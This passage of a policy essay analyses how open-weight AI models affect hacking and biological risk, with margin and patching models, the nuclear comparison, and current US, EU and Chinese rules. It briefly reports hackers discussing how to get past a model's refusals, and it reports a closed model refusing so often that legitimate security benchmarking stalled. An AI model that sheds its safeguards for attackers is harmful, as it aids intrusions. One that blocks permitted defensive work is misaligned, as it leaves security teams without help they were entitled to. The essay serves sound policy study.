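Supporters of open models argue that wide access helps defenders most. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the struggle will look more like fraud prevention than arms control, with defenders continually monitoring and strengthening their systems. In the clearest example of open models helping defenders, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in because commercial models had blocked its requests.

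The main reply is that attackers adapt faster. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI made this argument when he compared a ransomware crew with a hospital. The first weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.2 provide some evidence for it. Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past the model's refusals. Hugging Face described its defensive use three weeks later. But the forum discussions don't show that hackers had used the model in attacks, and one company's account doesn't show when most defenders started using it.

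SaferAI also tested the models' refusals. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. Those refusals would stop some criminals but also get in the way of legitimate security work.

One of the most impressive defensive results came from a closed model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the increase equally to the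 model and to better techniques for directing models and filtering their output.

This supports restricted access, at least for defenders who get it. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but say it is insufficient because schools, small hospitals and local utilities are less likely to be invited. The first model these organisations can use for this work may be a cheap open-weight one, which attackers will also have by then.

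### Whether defenders have enough time

The preparation window is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and its availability without safeguards. Let *L* be the capability lag and *w* any warning that defenders had before the closed model appeared. Let *a* be the time an attacker needs to mount an attack after the weights come out, and *D* the time defenders need to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Then

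margin = *w* + *L* + *a* − *D*

If the margin is positive, defenders finish first. For hacking, *a* may be only days, so we can treat it as zero. If defenders also get no advance warning, the margin is the lag minus the time they need.

Mozilla's experience gives a rough value of *D* for a well-run project. It fixed 423 bugs in a month, but users then had to install the new versions. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, largely to protect people who update slowly. If that period is three months, *D* is four months including the month of fixing, and a lag of four to seven months leaves a margin of zero to three months. If it is five months, *D* is six months, and the margin is between minus two and plus one. GLM-5.3's weights came out 4.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so even a defender with early access and a modern update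 system may only just have had enough time.

Many organisations would not finish patching before frontier capabilities reach openly available models. An industrial system that waits two years for a fix would remain exposed for 17 to 20 months after that point. Doubling the lag would shorten the exposure to between 10 and 16 months.

A head start also can't protect users from flaws that defenders fix later. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive the update. After each new fix, protection therefore depends on users installing the update before attackers exploit the flaw.

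The margin treats preparation as all or nothing, but computers get their fixes gradually. Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every *h* months. After a window of *W* months, the share still exposed is

2^(−*W*/*h*)

The half-lives in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Time for unpatched machines to halve | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
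| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |
| 36 months | 93% | 87% |

Three extra months of delay protect about 20% of all machines if the patching half-life is four months, but only about 5% if it is one month or three years. Delay therefore helps most when owners patch their systems within months. Most machines in the fastest group are patched before the extra delay begins, and the slowest group would need years of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues place power and water systems, which they most want to protect, in the slowest group.

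By the same formula, and assuming a four-month half-life, about 6% of the remaining unpatched machines would have been patched during Z.ai's eleven-day delay with GLM-5.3. Z.ai meant the delay for safety evaluation with selected security partners, who may have fixed serious flaws in that time, so the benefit could have been larger than this average.

### Biological risks

For biological attacks, both *a* and *D* are longer. A software update can't protect people from a new virus, and vaccines can take years to develop. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with a capable model must still obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Each of these steps takes time and gives defenders another chance to intervene.

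Governments would also want a much larger safety margin for biology than for most hacking, because being late could do more harm. A company can often restore hacked computers from backups, but a pathogen copies itself and can spread far beyond the place of the attack.

The time to prepare for open-weight models with some biological skills may already have run out. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. If the lag were the same as for hacking, open-weight models would have caught up with these models between October 2025 and March 2026. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, which fits that estimate. But AISI warns against drawing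 conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, and a high score on biology questions doesn't show that a model could help a novice carry out an attack.

A vaccine programme that began in mid-2025 would probably have missed this window. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could still help, because it works whichever model an attacker used, and even if they used none.

### One attacker or many users

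For a harm that needs only one attacker, knowing the number of users adds little. If a fraction *q* of a model's *N* users are willing and able to carry out an attack, the chance that there is at least one such person is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If each user independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 10,000 users and almost 100% with 100,000. Growth to a million users barely raises it. If each user instead adds a little to the total harm, as with mass-produced spam, growth from 100,000 to a million users makes the harm ten times worse.

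Uptake matters for longer if capable attackers are very rare. If one user in a million is a capable attacker, the chance that the model's users include at least one is about 10% at 100,000 users and 63% at a million. But this assumes that attackers are no more likely than other users to adopt the model early. People who want a model for hacking look for one, as the forum posts about GLM-5.2 suggest. They are therefore likely to be among its first users, and the preparation window for this kind of harm ends when the weights are released.

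For harms that grow with use, the total lag is a better guide. Measures that work after publication, such as persuading hosts to ban fraudsters, can still reduce the harm, because each user they stop would have added to it.

For both kinds of harm, it would be valuable to know how quickly defenders adopt defensive tools. Toner's strategy depends on how quickly hospitals and utilities do so, but public download and routing records don't show this.

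### The nuclear comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Their critics accept that nuclear nonproliferation worked to some extent. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that nuclear weapons are very hard to build without enriched uranium, a physical material. Enforcement still took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

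| Condition that helped nuclear denial | AI chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The key input is scarce and hard to make | Yes, few companies can make the best ones | No, anyone can copy a file |
| Inspectors can find and count it | Partly, since large data centres are visible from satellites | No |
| The amount needed stays roughly constant | No, it falls every year | No, smaller models catch up |
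| Seizing it removes the capability | Yes, until the owner replaces the chips | No, other copies remain |

Chips meet some of these conditions, so controlling them is the most plausible part of the comparison. The main weakness is that the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. At the 3.5-fold yearly saving in compute that Mertens and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 2,900 of the same chips in a year, 800 in two years and 70 in four.

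Published weights are more like a weapon's design than its fuel. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare dangerous weights to a bioweapon "cookbook", which nobody can take back after publication. A bomb design is of little use without uranium, whereas the hardware needed to hack with published weights is a computer that can run the model. For smaller models, that can be a gaming PC.

Biology is closer to the nuclear case because an attacker still needs physical materials and equipment, which governments can track without controlling any model. A policy that denies attackers those materials could work long after a model's weights become public.

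The nuclear powers also cooperated. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to help secure Russia's nuclear and chemical weapons materials, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. An agreement on open weights would have to include China, which has the strongest open-weight developers. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts, who have met since 2019, on whether their governments could coordinate against these risks. Even if they did, inspectors would find it harder to verify that nobody had published a model's weights than to check a stock of uranium.

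### Current rules on published weights

The main US measure is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It tells the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are advanced enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The review is voluntary, and the order disclaims any intention to require a licence for developing or publishing a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

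*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) report that the detailed framework leaves out American open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, though the government could review open-weight models later if they made a breakthrough. Outsiders can't check these reports against the framework, which was still secret in mid-October. At that time, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

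If these reports are right, the review can give the government up to a month's head start on a closed model, but it doesn't delay an open-weight equivalent. It also doesn't cover Chinese models, which usually end the capability lag.

US export controls have also restricted closed models the most. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule from the Biden administration covered some closed model weights but excluded published ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Such an interruption also denies defenders the models they need in order to prepare.

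Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar view from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who believes that open models may pose a higher risk but that developers of all powerful models should have them tested.

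The European Union's rules are the most comprehensive of those Özcan and colleagues reviewed in July 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice, meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, advises them to take core safety measures before releasing any general-purpose model, open or closed. The code does not ban the publication of open-weight models, but because developers can't easily monitor them after release, it emphasises safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on them.

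China's 2023 measures on generative AI also apply to both open and closed models, but they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster told reporters that Chinese rules focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. When they wrote, developers had no common standard for that decision, so one company could publish a model with minimal testing even if another would have considered it too dangerous to release.
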